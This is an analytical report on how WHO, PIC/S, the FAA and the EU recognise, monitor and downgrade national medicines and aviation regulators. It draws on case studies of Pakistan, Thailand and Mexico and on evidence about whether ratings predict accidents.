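The World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states meet, has set level 3 as the target. WHO estimated in 2025 that two out of three national regulators had not reached it. Mozambique reached level 3 in August 2026, but only for medicines and imported vaccines, according to WebWire's *Mozambique strengthens regulation of medicines and imported vaccines, boosting health protection*.

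A maturity level mostly describes the system a country has built. To become a WHO Listed Authority, a regulator also has to show that it performs well in practice. The policy, published by WHO (2021) and since revised to include medical devices, has these main conditions:

- The country's government asks for the listing.
- The regulator has reached at least maturity level 3 overall.
- It meets the relevant level 4 indicators for each function it wants WHO to list.
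- It passes a performance evaluation for those functions.

*Implementing the WHO-listed authority framework* (Salvati, 2024), a presentation by a WHO official, describes what this involves for marketing authorisation, the approval of medicines for sale. The regulator must meet the benchmarking tool's 31 sub-indicators for this function at levels 1 to 3, which cover areas such as laws, staff, money and procedures, and three more from level 4. WHO then checks whether the regulator gives companies good scientific advice, meets its deadlines and publishes its decisions. Finally, outside experts read two or three of the regulator's assessments of medicines and judge them on 24 points, including report quality and scientific rigour.

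Reading finished assessments is probably the best part of the evaluation, because a careful analysis of clinical trial data is much harder to fake than a handbook, which a regulator can copy from another country. As with watched inspections, the sample may be unrepresentative, since evaluators read only two or three of the hundreds of files that a large regulator handles.

An advisory group reviews the evaluation and recommends whether WHO should list the regulator. The group met in June 2025 to consider the regulators of Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, and WHO announced their listings in August, according to *WHO designates new WHO-Listed Authorities* (2025), an announcement from PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas.

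### Can a regulator be trusted for one task but not another?

WHO can list a regulator for particular functions and for particular products, such as medicines or vaccines. For example, it first listed Singapore's regulator in October 2023 and later added market surveillance and control (finding bad products already on sale), the World Patients Alliance reported. Between the two decisions, WHO endorsed other countries' reliance on some of Singapore's work but not on its market surveillance.

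WHO lists regulators by function, while the FAA's rating is only pass or fail. Listing by function could let WHO respond to a weakness in one department without casting doubt on the regulator's other work, which should make it easier to act.

So far this flexibility has hardly mattered. Of the 36 authorities listed by December 2024, 34 were listed for every function for both medicines and vaccines, and another was listed for every function for medicines. Salvati also reported complaints that the approach was convoluted and that it was hard to keep track of who was listed for what. Keeping track may get harder as WHO lists regulators with more uneven strengths.

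WHO also limits how much a listed authority can rely on other regulators. The authority may use another regulator's work in a targeted way, but it cannot be listed for a function if it simply accepts others' decisions, unless it has formally delegated the task through a legal arrangement. Without this rule, a country could rely on a regulator that was itself relying on another, and no regulator in the chain would need to be able to do the work well.

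In December 2025, WHO (2025) announced that it had listed Australia and Indonesia. That brought the total to 41 authorities from 39 countries, according to BioSpectrum Asia's *Australia and Indonesia achieve WHO Listed Authority status in medical products regulation* (2025).

The 41 regulators on WHO's list represent only ten separate systems, most of them in rich countries. Thirty-two of the regulators belong to the European medicines network, which WHO listed as one regional system. The other nine are the regulators of Australia, Canada, Indonesia, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States.

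### How does a WHO listing end?

A new listing is valid for five years unless WHO extends it. WHO renews listings through a risk-based process, which presumably means lighter checks for regulators that raise few concerns.

A regulator's first listing expires after five years unless WHO renews it. After the first renewal, the listing has no expiry date, and WHO monitors the regulator continuously instead. The regulator then stays listed until WHO decides to remove it. This saves WHO from repeating evaluations of strong regulators, but it removes the only automatic check just as the original evaluation is becoming out of date.

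WHO re-evaluates a listed regulator when a change or event casts serious doubt on its listing, concentrating on the area of concern. WHO then discusses the results with the regulator and the advisory group. It may de-list the regulator if the grounds for the listing no longer hold, and it publishes its decision and reasons. Removal should be easier than exclusion from PIC/S because the other listed regulators do not have to vote on it.

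The policy's general principles don't provide for cutting a listing back to fewer functions, though that would be a natural use of listing by function. WHO's more detailed guidance may allow it.

Like ICAO, WHO cannot make anyone act on its judgement. National regulators and the agencies that buy medicines decide how to use the list. If WHO removed a regulator from the list, other countries could still accept that regulator's approvals.

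### What happens to regulators that WHO has not evaluated?

The WHO list replaces an older label, "stringent regulatory authority". The Global Fund, which pays for medicines against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, published a definition of that label in 2008 to guide purchases. The definition was based on membership of what is now the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), a body that writes technical standards for medicines. After ICH changed its structure in 2015, WHO's expert committee limited the label to regulators that had been members before 23 October of that year.

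The label therefore depended on membership of a group. A regulator could not earn it by improving after 2015, and could apparently keep it even if it got worse. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Asian Development Bank used the label as one of the criteria for loans from a $9 billion vaccine facility, according to Devex's *WHO's new listed authority scheme and its benefits*.

WHO could not evaluate every trusted regulator at once, so it gave many of them transitional status based on their earlier recognition. WHO's *List of transitional WLAs* (2022) has 57 entries, counting the EU as one. Thirty-seven had the "stringent" label. Each of the other 20 had reached maturity level 3 or 4, had passed an older WHO assessment of vaccine regulators, or was a reference authority for the Americas.

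Transitional status ends on 31 March 2027. By the end of 2025, WHO had fully listed all 37 regulators with the "stringent" label, along with Indonesia, Singapore and South Korea. That left 17 without a full listing:

- Egypt, Ghana, India, Nigeria, Serbia, Tanzania, Thailand and Vietnam, which WHO had carried over because they were at maturity level 3
- Argentina, Brazil, Chile, China, Colombia, Cuba, Iran, Mexico and Russia, which WHO had carried over under the regional or vaccine labels

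WHO aims for every transitional regulator to be either listed or at maturity level 3 or 4 by the deadline. Regulators in the first group already meet the maturity requirement, as long as they keep their grades. Some in the second group may have reached level 3 since 2022. A regulator that has neither a full listing nor a high enough grade in April would lose WHO's endorsement. Salvati said WHO does not expect every regulator to become a listed authority now, but she recorded worries that the short transition could disrupt purchases of medicines and affect products that WHO has approved for UN agencies to buy.

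Losing transitional status would not be a downgrade in the usual sense, because WHO would not have found that the regulator had declined. Unlike most downgrade procedures, the deadline does not require anyone to collect evidence against a regulator or persuade other governments to act, because recognition expires unless the regulator earns it again. But a good regulator can lose its status because WHO was too busy to evaluate it. WHO could avoid that by extending the deadline, though this would make later deadlines less credible.

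Medical devices are at an earlier stage. In July 2026, WHO (2026) published an interim list of 12 device regulators:

- Australia
- Brazil
- Canada
- China
- the European device network
- Japan
- Russia
- Singapore
- South Korea
- Switzerland
- the United Kingdom
- the United States

WHO again started with membership instead of evaluation, drawing the list from regulators its own approval programme already recognised and from the management committee of the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, where regulators coordinate their rules. The status will last five years from the day WHO publishes its guidance on evaluating device regulators, so it cannot expire before July 2031. WHO was still finalising the full evaluation process when it released the list, according to DevelopmentAid's *WHO releases first interim list of regulatory authorities for medical devices*.

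Russia shows how much the two methods can differ. WHO put it on an interim list for devices without a new evaluation, while PIC/S froze its application to join because assessors could not safely visit. The two decisions concern different products, and neither is a finding that Russian regulators are good or bad.

### Has any medicines regulator been removed?

WHO does not appear to have removed any authority from its list by the end of 2025. It listed three authorities in October 2023, 33 in May 2024, three in August 2025 and two that December. These additions sum to 41, the total after the December listings.

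There is no known exclusion from PIC/S either, though the evidence is less complete. PIC/S had 56 members at the end of 2023, and Jordan became the 57th in January 2026, so probably no member left in between. PIC/S mentioned no suspension in its account of the six reassessments in 2023. These facts don't rule out an earlier exclusion, or a temporary suspension, which might not change the number of members.

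WHO's clean record means very little so far. Its oldest listings run until October 2028, so none has yet come up for renewal. WHO has also mostly listed wealthy, experienced regulators, which are unlikely to collapse within three years.

PIC/S has been reassessing its members for 25 years, and its record is harder to explain. Careful screening at entry must explain part of it. Applicants spend years preparing, and weak ones can find out where they fall short before they apply. But strict entry checks can't stop a regulator from losing its budget or its best inspectors ten years later. Aviation regulators often score lower when ICAO audits them again. Medicines inspectorates may be more stable, but it would be surprising if none of PIC/S's more than 50 members had ever seriously declined.

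Quiet correction probably explains more of the lack of exclusions. A reassessment takes long enough for a member to fix its faults before the committee considers the final report. PIC/S was monitoring corrective action by both new and reassessed members in 2023, so its teams evidently do find faults. If members fix them, the lack of exclusions is a sign of success. However, PIC/S's annual report does not describe the faults or their severity, so outsiders can't tell a regulator that fixed its faults from one that was judged leniently.

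Members' reluctance to suspend or exclude one another would produce the same record. An assessor who recommends suspending a colleague's agency may face that colleague's questions at the next reassessment, and a single member can block an exclusion. There is no direct evidence that PIC/S has ever spared a failing member for these reasons. Still, the rules make leniency easy, and South Africa kept its membership for years without a completed reassessment.

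Members also have little need to exclude one another. PIC/S does not oblige them to accept each other's inspections, so a regulator that no longer trusts another can protect its own patients by sending its own inspectors to the factories, without saying anything in public. Countries that can't afford to send inspectors abroad don't have this protection, and they may keep relying on the weak inspectorate because it is still a member.

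## How long does a weakened regulator stay trusted, and can limits start sooner?

The lag between a regulator's decline and its loss of recognition consists of four delays:

1. **Decline to first evidence.** The regulator is getting worse, but nobody abroad can tell.
2. **Evidence to formal review.** Foreign authorities have reason to worry but have not begun an assessment.
3. **Review to decision.** Assessors examine the regulator, and it answers their findings.
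4. **Decision to effect.** The foreign authority has decided, but the restrictions have not started.

Outsiders can usually date only the review and what follows it. Costa Rica's review took about seven months, with a meeting about the results in February 2019 and the downgrade on 13 May, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *FAA Downgrades Costa Rica’s IASA Rating* (2019). The ban on new US flights came with the downgrade. But nobody has established when the Costa Rican regulator stopped meeting ICAO's standards. The seven months would be a small part of the total lag whether that happened in 2016, about three years before the downgrade, or in 2008, about eleven years before.

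Malaysia's dates have the same gap. The FAA put the country in Category 1 in 2003, reassessed it in April 2019, discussed the results in July and then downgraded it. The announcement doesn't show when the decline began or when the FAA first suspected it. India's timeline is easier to follow, because ICAO raised safety concerns nine months before the FAA returned.

### How quickly did other countries act on Pakistan?

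On 22 May 2020 a Pakistan International Airlines (PIA) Airbus A320 crashed, killing 97 of the 99 people aboard and one person on the ground (AIN, *Pakistan Back on a Safety Track, Promises Aviation Minister*, 2022). In late June Pakistan's aviation minister told parliament that many of the country's pilots held doubtful licences. Pakistan grounded 262 airline pilots suspected of cheating in their licence tests (Hassan, *ICAO withdraws safety objection after Pakistan pilot scandal*, 2022).

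| Date | Event | Time since the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Late June 2020 | The minister's disclosure | About a month |
| 1 July 2020 | EASA suspends PIA and a second airline, Vision Air International | 40 days |
| 15 July 2020 | The FAA puts Pakistan in Category 2 | 54 days |
| 18 September 2020 | ICAO issues a significant safety concern | 119 days |
| 4 January 2022 | ICAO declares the concern resolved | 19 months |
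| By December 2024 | EASA lets PIA fly to the EU again | About four and a half years |

EASA acted within days of the disclosure, suspending the two airlines' authorisations for six months. ch-aviation's *EASA bans PIA, Vision Air over fake pilot licences* reported that they could keep flying until 3 July to complete planned services, so the suspension took effect only a couple of days after the decision. Although EASA suspended individual airlines, its reason was "concerns about the capability of competent authorities" to keep Pakistani airlines up to international standards.

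Aviation Week's *EASA Suspends Pakistani Airlines' Operating Authority* noted that Pakistan was still in Category 1 at that point. The FAA downgraded it two weeks later. The Pakistani regulator can hardly have collapsed in two weeks, so its Category 1 rating had probably been wrong for some time before the FAA learned enough to change it.

The FAA didn't mention a visit to Pakistan in its announcement, and three weeks during a pandemic was very little time to arrange one, so it probably relied on other sources. The freeze restricted little, because no airline was operating regular scheduled flights between Pakistan and the US. The US Department of Transportation also revoked PIA's permission for special flights, according to Dawn (2022).

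ICAO was the last of the three bodies to act on Pakistan, although it had warned India and Thailand before the FAA downgraded them. Business Recorder dates ICAO's warning to Pakistan to 18 September. A working paper sympathetic to Pakistan, prepared for ICAO's Assembly, describes corrective work as already under way by then.

### How old was the problem?

The licensing failure was at least two years old by then. In 2018 a PIA aircraft skidded off the runway at Panjgur. Investigators noticed that the test date on the pilot's licence was a public holiday, when he couldn't have taken the test. AirlineGeeks' *Pakistani Airlines May Be Barred From 188 Countries* (2020) reported that this led to a wider inquiry, which found that 30% of Pakistani licences were fraudulent. The ICAO working paper also dates the first reports of irregular exams to 2018.

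That pilot already had his licence when the aircraft left the runway, so the failure must have begun earlier. It is unclear whether any foreign authority knew of the irregularities in 2018. If none did, nearly all of the delay was spent waiting for evidence to reach authorities outside Pakistan. If one did, it waited about two years before acting. Either way, the formal process in Europe took about a week, so speeding it up would have barely shortened the total delay.

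The evidence that led foreign authorities to act came from Pakistan's own government, not a foreign audit, and a less candid minister might have kept it quiet for longer. The response may have made other governments less candid, since PIA lost its European flights for more than four years as a result of the disclosure. Any scheme that relies on regulators to report their own problems also gives them a reason to hide those problems, and quick penalties strengthen that incentive.

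Acting quickly also sacrificed some accuracy. The 262 grounded pilots were suspects, and EASA acted before Pakistan could have examined each case properly. That was defensible, because passengers could have been at risk while Pakistan investigated whether the pilots had passed their exams. But PIA lost its access to Europe based on a preliminary account.

### Why did it take so long to restore trust?

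EASA set the suspension at six months, but it lasted almost four and a half years. In December 2020 the agency extended it and said it would not lift the restrictions until ICAO had audited the regulator, Dawn reported. ICAO audited the regulator in late 2021 and closed its safety concern on 4 January 2022. The aviation minister then said PIA planned to restart flights to Europe and the UK by mid-March.

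EASA (2022) replied to PIA that month that closing the concern was an important step but not enough. In EASA's view, the warning had shown that the regulator had become seriously worse at certifying and overseeing airlines, and talks with the European Commission had since shown that the regulator's oversight as a whole needed attention.

The working paper for ICAO's Assembly argued, to the contrary, that member states must acknowledge the results of an ICAO audit, particularly when the audit raises no serious concerns. EASA had the stronger argument on safety, because the end of an immediate danger in pilot licensing doesn't show that a regulator is generally sound. Pakistan still had some reason to feel that EASA had changed its requirements, since EASA had itself made the ICAO audit a condition.

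Europe's decisions were also confusing. The Commission found no grounds for putting Pakistani airlines on the Air Safety List, according to Dawn's *EU bar on Pakistani airlines unchanged*, but PIA still couldn't fly to Europe because EASA's suspension was separate. A Pakistani minister cited the good news from the EU as a sign that flights would soon resume, but a Commission spokesperson then confirmed that PIA remained suspended, Dawn reported.

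EASA eventually announced that it had "re-established sufficient confidence" in the Pakistani regulator, according to Hit 96.7's *EU safety agency lifts ban on Pakistan national airline*. Aviation24.be's *EU updates Air Safety List* reported that another Pakistani airline, Airblue, also received an authorisation. The United States may not have restored recognition, because Pakistan was off the FAA's list by April 2025.

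### Russia's open breach

Russia's breach in 2022 was much easier to see. The Chicago Convention doesn't allow an aircraft to be validly registered in two countries at once, so Russia breached it by re-registering leased Western aircraft. Because the breach was a matter of record, other governments could act without a long assessment of Russia's inspectors and files.

Most regulators decline less visibly. A foreign authority then has to conduct a review, and the country's airlines normally keep all their privileges until it ends. In 2022 the FAA tried to start limiting those privileges before the review was over.

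### What did the FAA's 2022 policy do?

The FAA published the policy in the Federal Register on 28 September 2022, and it took effect the same day. Under the earlier rules, a country's airlines could keep adding US flights until the FAA had finished its reassessment and put the country in Category 2. The new policy moved the freeze to the beginning of the process:

1. The FAA analysed the risk from each rated country at least once a year, and again whenever it received new safety information.
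2. If a Category 1 country looked risky, the FAA could raise its concerns informally and ask for talks.
3. If the talks didn't settle the matter, the FAA would formally notify the regulator of a reassessment.
4. Once notified, the country's airlines could not expand their direct US flights or carry American airlines' codes on more flights than before.
5. The FAA would also stop accepting the regulator's approvals under any bilateral aviation safety agreement.
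6. The usual assessment and final discussions would follow, and only then a rating.

A bilateral aviation safety agreement lets two authorities accept each other's technical approvals, such as those for aircraft designs or repair workshops. Halting that acceptance could hurt manufacturers and workshops as well as airlines. The FAA would, in effect, have suspended part of its recognition of a regulator before deciding whether the regulator had failed.

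The FAA was unclear about when the limits would start. In one passage it tied them to a notice that raised a safety concern and identified the country for reassessment, which suggests the formal stage. A few lines later it said they ran from "informal notification" to the end of the assessment. Lawyers also summarised the trigger differently. Cozen O'Connor's *FAA Modifies International Aviation Safety Assessment Program* (2022) describes the limits as starting when the FAA notified a regulator of its concerns, while Eckert Seamans' *FAA Proposes Changes to IASA Program* (2024) describes them as starting when the FAA determined that a reassessment was necessary. If informal notification was enough, a quiet warning between officials would have stopped an airline from opening a new route.

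One of the FAA's stated aims was "freedom from external pressures to delay safety oversight responsibilities". Under the older rules, a government that expects to fail the assessment benefits from delaying it, because its airlines can keep expanding until then. If a freeze is already in place, delay costs the airlines money, so the government has a reason to finish the assessment soon. This is probably the best argument for the policy, and it holds even if the freeze doesn't make any flight safer.

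### Which warning signs did the FAA use?

The FAA grouped its risk indicators under five headings.

| Group | What the FAA considered |
|---|---|
| US economic authority | Existing or newly requested US flights and code-shares; the Department of Transportation's own priorities |
| Governance and safety culture | Oversight work contracted out; known safety problems left unresolved; airlines wet-leasing aircraft to other countries; complaints |
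| IASA information | Time since the last assessment; other signs that Category 1 may no longer be deserved |
| ICAO requirements | Poor audit results; promised corrections not made; audit information more than two years old |
| FAA information | Faults found on parked aircraft; problems at FAA-approved firms in the country; technical assistance under way; congressional inquiries; how existing agreements are working |

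The indicators under US economic authority measure how many American passengers are exposed to a regulator's mistakes, not how good the regulator is. They are a sensible way to decide which regulators to assess first, but they mean that a failing regulator with few US flights will be among the last assessed.

None of the listed indicators directly covers a regulator's budget or how many inspectors it has lost. Mexico's budget cuts went on for years before its 2021 downgrade, and a national budget is often public. The FAA could consider such facts under its catch-all for other signs, but naming them would have been an easy way to get evidence sooner. The five groups of indicators probably wouldn't have revealed Pakistan's irregular exams until somebody reported them. The FAA also published no weights or thresholds, so a foreign regulator couldn't work out how close it was to a reassessment.

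### How long does a rating stay reliable?

The FAA based its finding that a rating becomes unreliable after two years without contact on its "experience and analysis". It counted only three kinds of contact: an airline from the country flying to the United States with FAA operating permission, an American airline having its code on that country's flights, or the FAA helping the regulator correct known faults. Other dealings didn't count because the FAA didn't think they revealed much about a regulator's abilities.

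The policy statement includes no data to support the two-year figure. When the FAA returned to the subject in 2024, it wrote that ratings are unreliable without significant contact, but no longer said after how long. It still proposed removing inactive countries from the list after two years, and asked whether another period would be better. The figure is therefore best treated as an experienced agency's rule of thumb.

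The FAA treated ICAO audit information as of limited value after two years. Even as a rule of thumb, that limit is awkward for the other schemes. ICAO carried out 26 full audits in 2023 and 2024 combined, equal to 14% of the 187 countries it had audited. By the FAA's measure, most full audits were of limited value by the end of 2024, though shorter visits had updated some of the results.

Contact doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice a decline, either. Mexican airlines flew to the United States throughout the years when their regulator was losing funding and inspectors. The FAA had plenty of contact with Mexico but didn't downgrade it a second time until 2021.

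### Why did the FAA suspend the policy?

The FAA suspended the policy on 16 August 2024, less than two years after it took effect, and the 2013 policy remained active. The same day, it proposed a replacement and invited comments until 16 September under docket FAA-2024-2058. It said it had received "inquiries and questions" about the 2022 changes and wanted to let the public comment before adopting them permanently.

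The FAA didn't identify the critics or describe their complaints, and there is little other public evidence about what they objected to. Aviation Week's *FAA Proposes International Aviation Safety Assessment Changes* and Eckert Seamans both attributed the proposal to confusion over the earlier changes, which would fit the conflicting passages about when the freeze began. Law360's headline, *FAA's Int'l Aviation Program Tweaks May Hurt Non-US Carriers*, points to a more substantial objection. A freeze on foreign airlines leaves American competitors free to expand on the same routes.

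A new law may also have contributed. Since May 2024, *Title 49* of the U.S. Code has required the FAA to follow set steps. After finding that a country doesn't comply, the agency must notify it and request final discussions within 90 days. If the country hasn't corrected the problem when those discussions end, the FAA may restrict its airlines. The FAA can act immediately only if it determines that a condition threatens the safety of passengers, aircraft or crew. An automatic freeze at the start of every reassessment is hard to reconcile with those steps. The FAA didn't give this as its reason, but it suspended the policy three months after the law passed, and the replacement uses the same 90-day period.

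Under the proposal, notice of a reassessment would lead only to the "Category 1*" label. The assessors would give their findings orally before the assessment ended and then in writing, and the regulator would have at least 15 days to prepare for the final discussions. Restrictions would follow only if the FAA then put the country in Category 2. The proposal drops the automatic freeze and the general halt to accepting approvals, but the FAA would keep its power to act immediately on a known danger.

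The FAA doesn't appear to have adopted the proposal. In July 2026 the FAA's page of definitions still had only the two ordinary ratings.

If the 2013 policy still applies, Mexico's airlines can add US flights until the decision due in February 2027, six months after FAA inspectors visited and found the faults. Under the 2022 policy, the freeze on added flights would have started before the inspectors arrived.

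### Is it fair to restrict airlines before the verdict?

An early freeze punishes airlines for a failing that their regulator may not have, before the regulator has had a formal chance to answer. India's case shows how long a false alarm could restrict airlines. The FAA took about 18 months from its 2021 audit to confirm that India would keep Category 1, and most of that time fell before the new policy began. If a freeze had applied throughout, Indian airlines would have spent longer under provisional limits than they spent in Category 2 after the 2014 downgrade, even though India ultimately passed.

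An early freeze on new flights would only partly protect passengers if an airline already flies to the United States. Suppose the airline has ten daily US flights and wants to add two. The freeze would block the two new flights, but the other ten would continue under the same weak regulator. For a new airline with no US flights, the freeze would prevent all the exposure, but it would also keep the airline out of the US market for as long as the review lasts. Early limits would be easier to justify in a field where most of the danger came from new approvals that nobody could undo.

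Automatic limits are meant to protect the public during a review, but they might also make reviews start later. FAA officials can send a notice on fairly thin evidence if it has no immediate consequences. If the notice stops a friendly country's airlines from expanding, officials will want to be surer first, and other parts of the US government will want a say.

A deadline on the freeze would remove some of the unfairness. The limits could lapse after, say, 90 days unless the FAA had published findings. This would put pressure on both sides to finish. The FAA could also reserve early limits for strong evidence, such as an admission like Pakistan's, and use an ordinary notice when a country only scores badly on the risk indicators. The 2024 law already allows that distinction.

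EASA's handling of TAAG Angola Airlines suggests that another option is to keep the hearing but shorten it. EASA audited the airline on 3 and 4 April 2025 and found the Angolan regulator's oversight incomplete and below international standards. On 30 April it told TAAG that it intended to suspend its authorisation and gave it two weeks, until 14 May, to take immediate measures and correct the faults, according to the European Commission. A decision was therefore possible less than six weeks after the audit, compared with seven months for Costa Rica, though EASA had only one airline to examine, while the FAA has to assess a whole regulator.

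## Do downgrades follow safety, or politics and money?

Acting sooner helps only if the rating correctly identifies weak regulators. Countries with poor ratings have more accidents on average, but this is weaker evidence for the ratings' accuracy than it looks, and it cannot show whether any particular country deserved its downgrade.

### Do countries with poor ratings have more accidents?

Spence, Fanjoy and colleagues (2015), in *International standardization compliance in aviation*, compared how far ICAO's member states complied with its standards with the fatality rates of their commercial airlines. They used negative binomial regression, which suits counts of rare, clustered events such as air crash deaths. Compliance was related to fatality rates, but so were a country's GDP and population. Spence's 2013 master's thesis of the same title found that the fatality rate fell as compliance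 rose, regardless of a country's wealth or the size of its airline industry.

ICAO reached a similar conclusion about its own audits. When it had audited 93% of its members, it reported that audit scores "correlate with accident rates", according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

There seems to be no comparable test of the FAA's categories. *Conforming with ICAO safety oversight standards* (Button, Clarke and colleagues, 2004) analysed IASA results to find out why some countries conform to ICAO standards and others don't, but did not test whether Category 2 countries have more crashes.

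The main difficulty with all such studies is that rich countries have both better regulators and fewer crashes. Oster, Strong and Zorn (2013), in *Analyzing aviation safety*, cite estimates for 2000–2007 in which a passenger's risk of dying on a flight was 1 in 14 million on airlines from the richest countries and more than seventeen times as high, 1 in 800,000, on those from the least developed. Any score that roughly tracks wealth will therefore "predict" accidents, even if the auditors learn nothing useful. Spence's thesis offers some reassurance about wealth, but political instability is another possible explanation. Faure and Cáceres Malachowski (2025), in *Political Turbulence and Aviation Safety*, analysed accidents worldwide from 1996 to 2022 and found that politically unstable countries had worse safety records. Instability might cause crashes partly by weakening the regulator, in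 which case a low audit score would reflect a real problem with oversight, but it might also cause them in ways that have nothing to do with inspectors.

ICAO has also compared accidents before and after its audits began. It took the lowest fatal accident rate of 1975–1999, applied it to later traffic, and compared the result with the number of fatal accidents that actually happened up to 2024. The actual number fell. ICAO gives its audits part of the credit, along with technology and other oversight measures, but doesn't separate their effects. The comparison also assumes that without audits the accident rate would have stopped improving in 1999, which is hard to believe. Oster and colleagues note, for instance, that devices that warn pilots when they are getting too close to the ground have nearly eliminated one type of crash in the aircraft that carry them.

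### Why do rare accidents make the test weak?

*Moving Up* (Barnett, 2013) compared the risk of death per flight in the richest countries and in 21 "advancing" ones, using the roughly 150 million scheduled passenger flights worldwide in 2008–2012. The advancing group includes India, Malaysia, Mexico, the Philippines and Thailand, all of which the FAA has put in Category 2 at some time. The risk was three times as high in the advancing group, but there were so few fatal crashes that the difference was not statistically significant.

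The threefold gap between the two groups almost disappears when risk is measured per passenger (1 in 16 million against 1 in 18 million), because the aircraft that crashed in advancing countries carried fewer people than average.

Two years without a fatal crash in a single country is little evidence that a downgrade was a mistake, because such crashes are rare even under a bad regulator. Suppose a country's airlines make 200,000 flights a year and, under a sound regulator, one flight in two million ends in a fatal crash. The expected number of fatal crashes over two years is 400,000 ÷ 2,000,000 = 0.2. If the regulator has decayed so badly that the risk has tripled, the expected number is 0.6. The Poisson probability of no fatal crash in those two years is then still about 55% (*e*⁻⁰·⁶), compared with 82% (*e*⁻⁰·²) under the sound regulator.

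Counting non-fatal accidents gives researchers more data, but these are getting rarer too. According to IATA, the airlines' trade association, there was one accident for every 268,703 flights in 2005 and one for every 760,000 in 2025. The data are also probably poorest for the countries whose ratings most need checking. IATA says many countries seem to have lost the capacity to investigate accidents properly, and accident investigation is countries' weakest subject in ICAO's audits, at 56%. Traffic figures are also missing for many of the airlines that have fatal crashes, so Oster and colleagues could not calculate reliable rates for much of the world.

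Better data would not solve another problem. If a downgrade works, the regulator improves, and the crash that would have shown that the downgrade was justified never happens.

The studies are therefore decent evidence that audit scores contain some information about safety across many countries, but they don't show whether a rater drew the line between pass and fail in the right place. Checking whether different raters agree about the same regulator is more useful for that.

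### Did the EU disagree with the FAA about Thailand?

The FAA downgraded Thailand on 1 December 2015. Nine days later, the EU updated its Air Safety List, which names banned and restricted airlines, and included no Thai airlines. Japan and South Korea had already blocked new flights by Thai airlines after ICAO's warning in March, according to the aviation news site 50 Sky Shades.

| Authority | Response to Thailand in 2015 | Existing flights |
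|---|---|---|
| Japan and South Korea | Blocked new flights | Continued |
| United States | Put Thailand in Category 2, which blocks new flights | None to continue |
| European Union | No ban, but more inspections of parked Thai aircraft | Continued |

Experts from EASA visited the Thai regulator from 9 to 12 November and found it "relatively weak and overloaded", according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/2322* (2015). Their observations matched ICAO's. But they were encouraged that the government had turned the old aviation department into an autonomous authority within months and was recruiting inspectors. The Commission concluded that Thailand was clearly committed to improving, and that the safety information on its airlines did not justify a ban.

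Both decisions are defensible because the two authorities were judging different things. The FAA was judging the regulator, which plainly fell short of ICAO standards, while the EU was judging whether the airlines were safe enough to let in. Category 2 stopped no Thai flights, but an EU ban would have ended Thai Airways' services to Europe, so it is reasonable to want stronger evidence for a ban. The EU also had a further check, because two Thai airlines had applied for EASA's new authorisation and each would have to satisfy its assessors. The European Commission said in a press release, *Aviation* (2015), that it could still list Thai airlines later.

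Thailand told the EU's committee that it planned to adopt European aviation rules and was signing contracts with EASA and other European partners to help it do so. EASA was therefore advising on whether to trust a regulator that was about to become its client. Nothing suggests that this influenced the result, but an outsider cannot rule it out. An outsider also cannot rule out such influence at the FAA, which sells technical assistance to regulators it rates.

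The agreement on the facts is also weaker evidence than it seems. EASA went to Thailand to review the faults ICAO had found, and the Bangkok Post reported that a recent European audit largely followed ICAO's checklist. The Commission also uses FAA reports. Three bodies that read each other's findings and use the same checklist are likely to miss the same problems.

The EU was sometimes stricter than the FAA. The FAA restored India's Category 1 rating in April 2015. That October, the Commission held talks with the Indian regulator, found that it needed to do more in several areas, and asked member states to prioritise inspections of Indian aircraft.

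The December 2015 regulation also shows how far the EU's bans depart from ICAO's warnings. At least five of the countries it discusses had an unresolved significant safety concern. Airlines from Nepal and, with one exception, Kazakhstan stayed banned, but the EU imposed no ban on airlines from Botswana, Lebanon or Thailand. For Lebanon, the Commission gave some weight to the fact that Middle East Airlines was hiring outside auditors to make up for its regulator's lack of oversight. Taiwan had no such warning, but its airline TransAsia had suffered two fatal crashes within about a year. The EU imposed no ban there either, after hearing that Taiwan's regulator had frozen TransAsia's operations at their existing level for a year.

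These are sensible distinctions, but they rest on judgements about sincerity, which nobody can measure. The FAA makes such judgements too. John Barbagallo, then manager of its international programmes division, told the Flight Safety Foundation that assessors check whether a country has the "political will" to comply. A government's will to reform does matter, as Mexico's repeated relapses show, but a friendly government could get the benefit of the doubt on this kind of criterion.

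### Did Mexico's 2021 downgrade protect American airlines?

Rogelio Rodríguez, an aviation lawyer and former official of Mexico's civil aviation agency, told Courthouse News that the technical grounds for the FAA's downgrade of Mexico masked economic motives, and called it "a protectionist measure for the American market" (*FAA restores Mexico's top air safety rating*, 2023). The downgrade also came just as travel was recovering from the pandemic. Diana Olivares, who headed the Mexican airlines' chamber, complained more mildly that foreign airlines had been free to expand at Mexico's expense (Skift, 2023).

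American airlines did gain market share, but that doesn't show what motivated the downgrades, because a freeze on foreign airlines helps their competitors whether or not the foreign regulator deserved to be downgraded.

The evidence about the regulator itself mostly contradicts Rodríguez. Budget cuts had left the agency short of inspectors, and in 2026 the transport ministry admitted that three US audits had found the same failings. The Mexican government would be unlikely to confirm the findings if they were a pretext.

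The downgrade also hurt the American airline Delta by ending its code-share on Aeroméxico's flights. Delta executive Glen Hauenstein called Aeroméxico "incredibly safe" and blamed the Mexican regulator for "not having some of the right protocols in place", according to Travel Weekly's *FAA downgrades Mexico civil aviation authority's safety rating*. Delta had a commercial reason to praise its partner, but none to agree with the FAA about the regulator.

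The timing of Mexico's downgrade looks ordinary. It came about seven months after the FAA began its audit, the same as for Costa Rica, a much smaller market. The wait to regain the rating is slightly more suspicious, though it was not far from the 65 days the FAA has normally allowed before final discussions. The FAA finished its last audit in June 2023 and restored the rating in mid-September, although a source at the Mexican regulator told Reuters that the audit had found only three low-level concerns, as Skift reported.

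The FAA's motives could still be mixed. It decides when to start a reassessment, and its list of reasons for starting one has included "U.S. Government interest". An official could have chosen a convenient moment to look for real faults. A proper test would check whether the FAA treated countries with similar faults alike, regardless of their commercial importance to American airlines. The Thai case is some evidence against protectionism, since no Thai airline was flying to the United States. But one case is weak evidence, and researchers cannot match countries by their faults while the FAA keeps its reports confidential.

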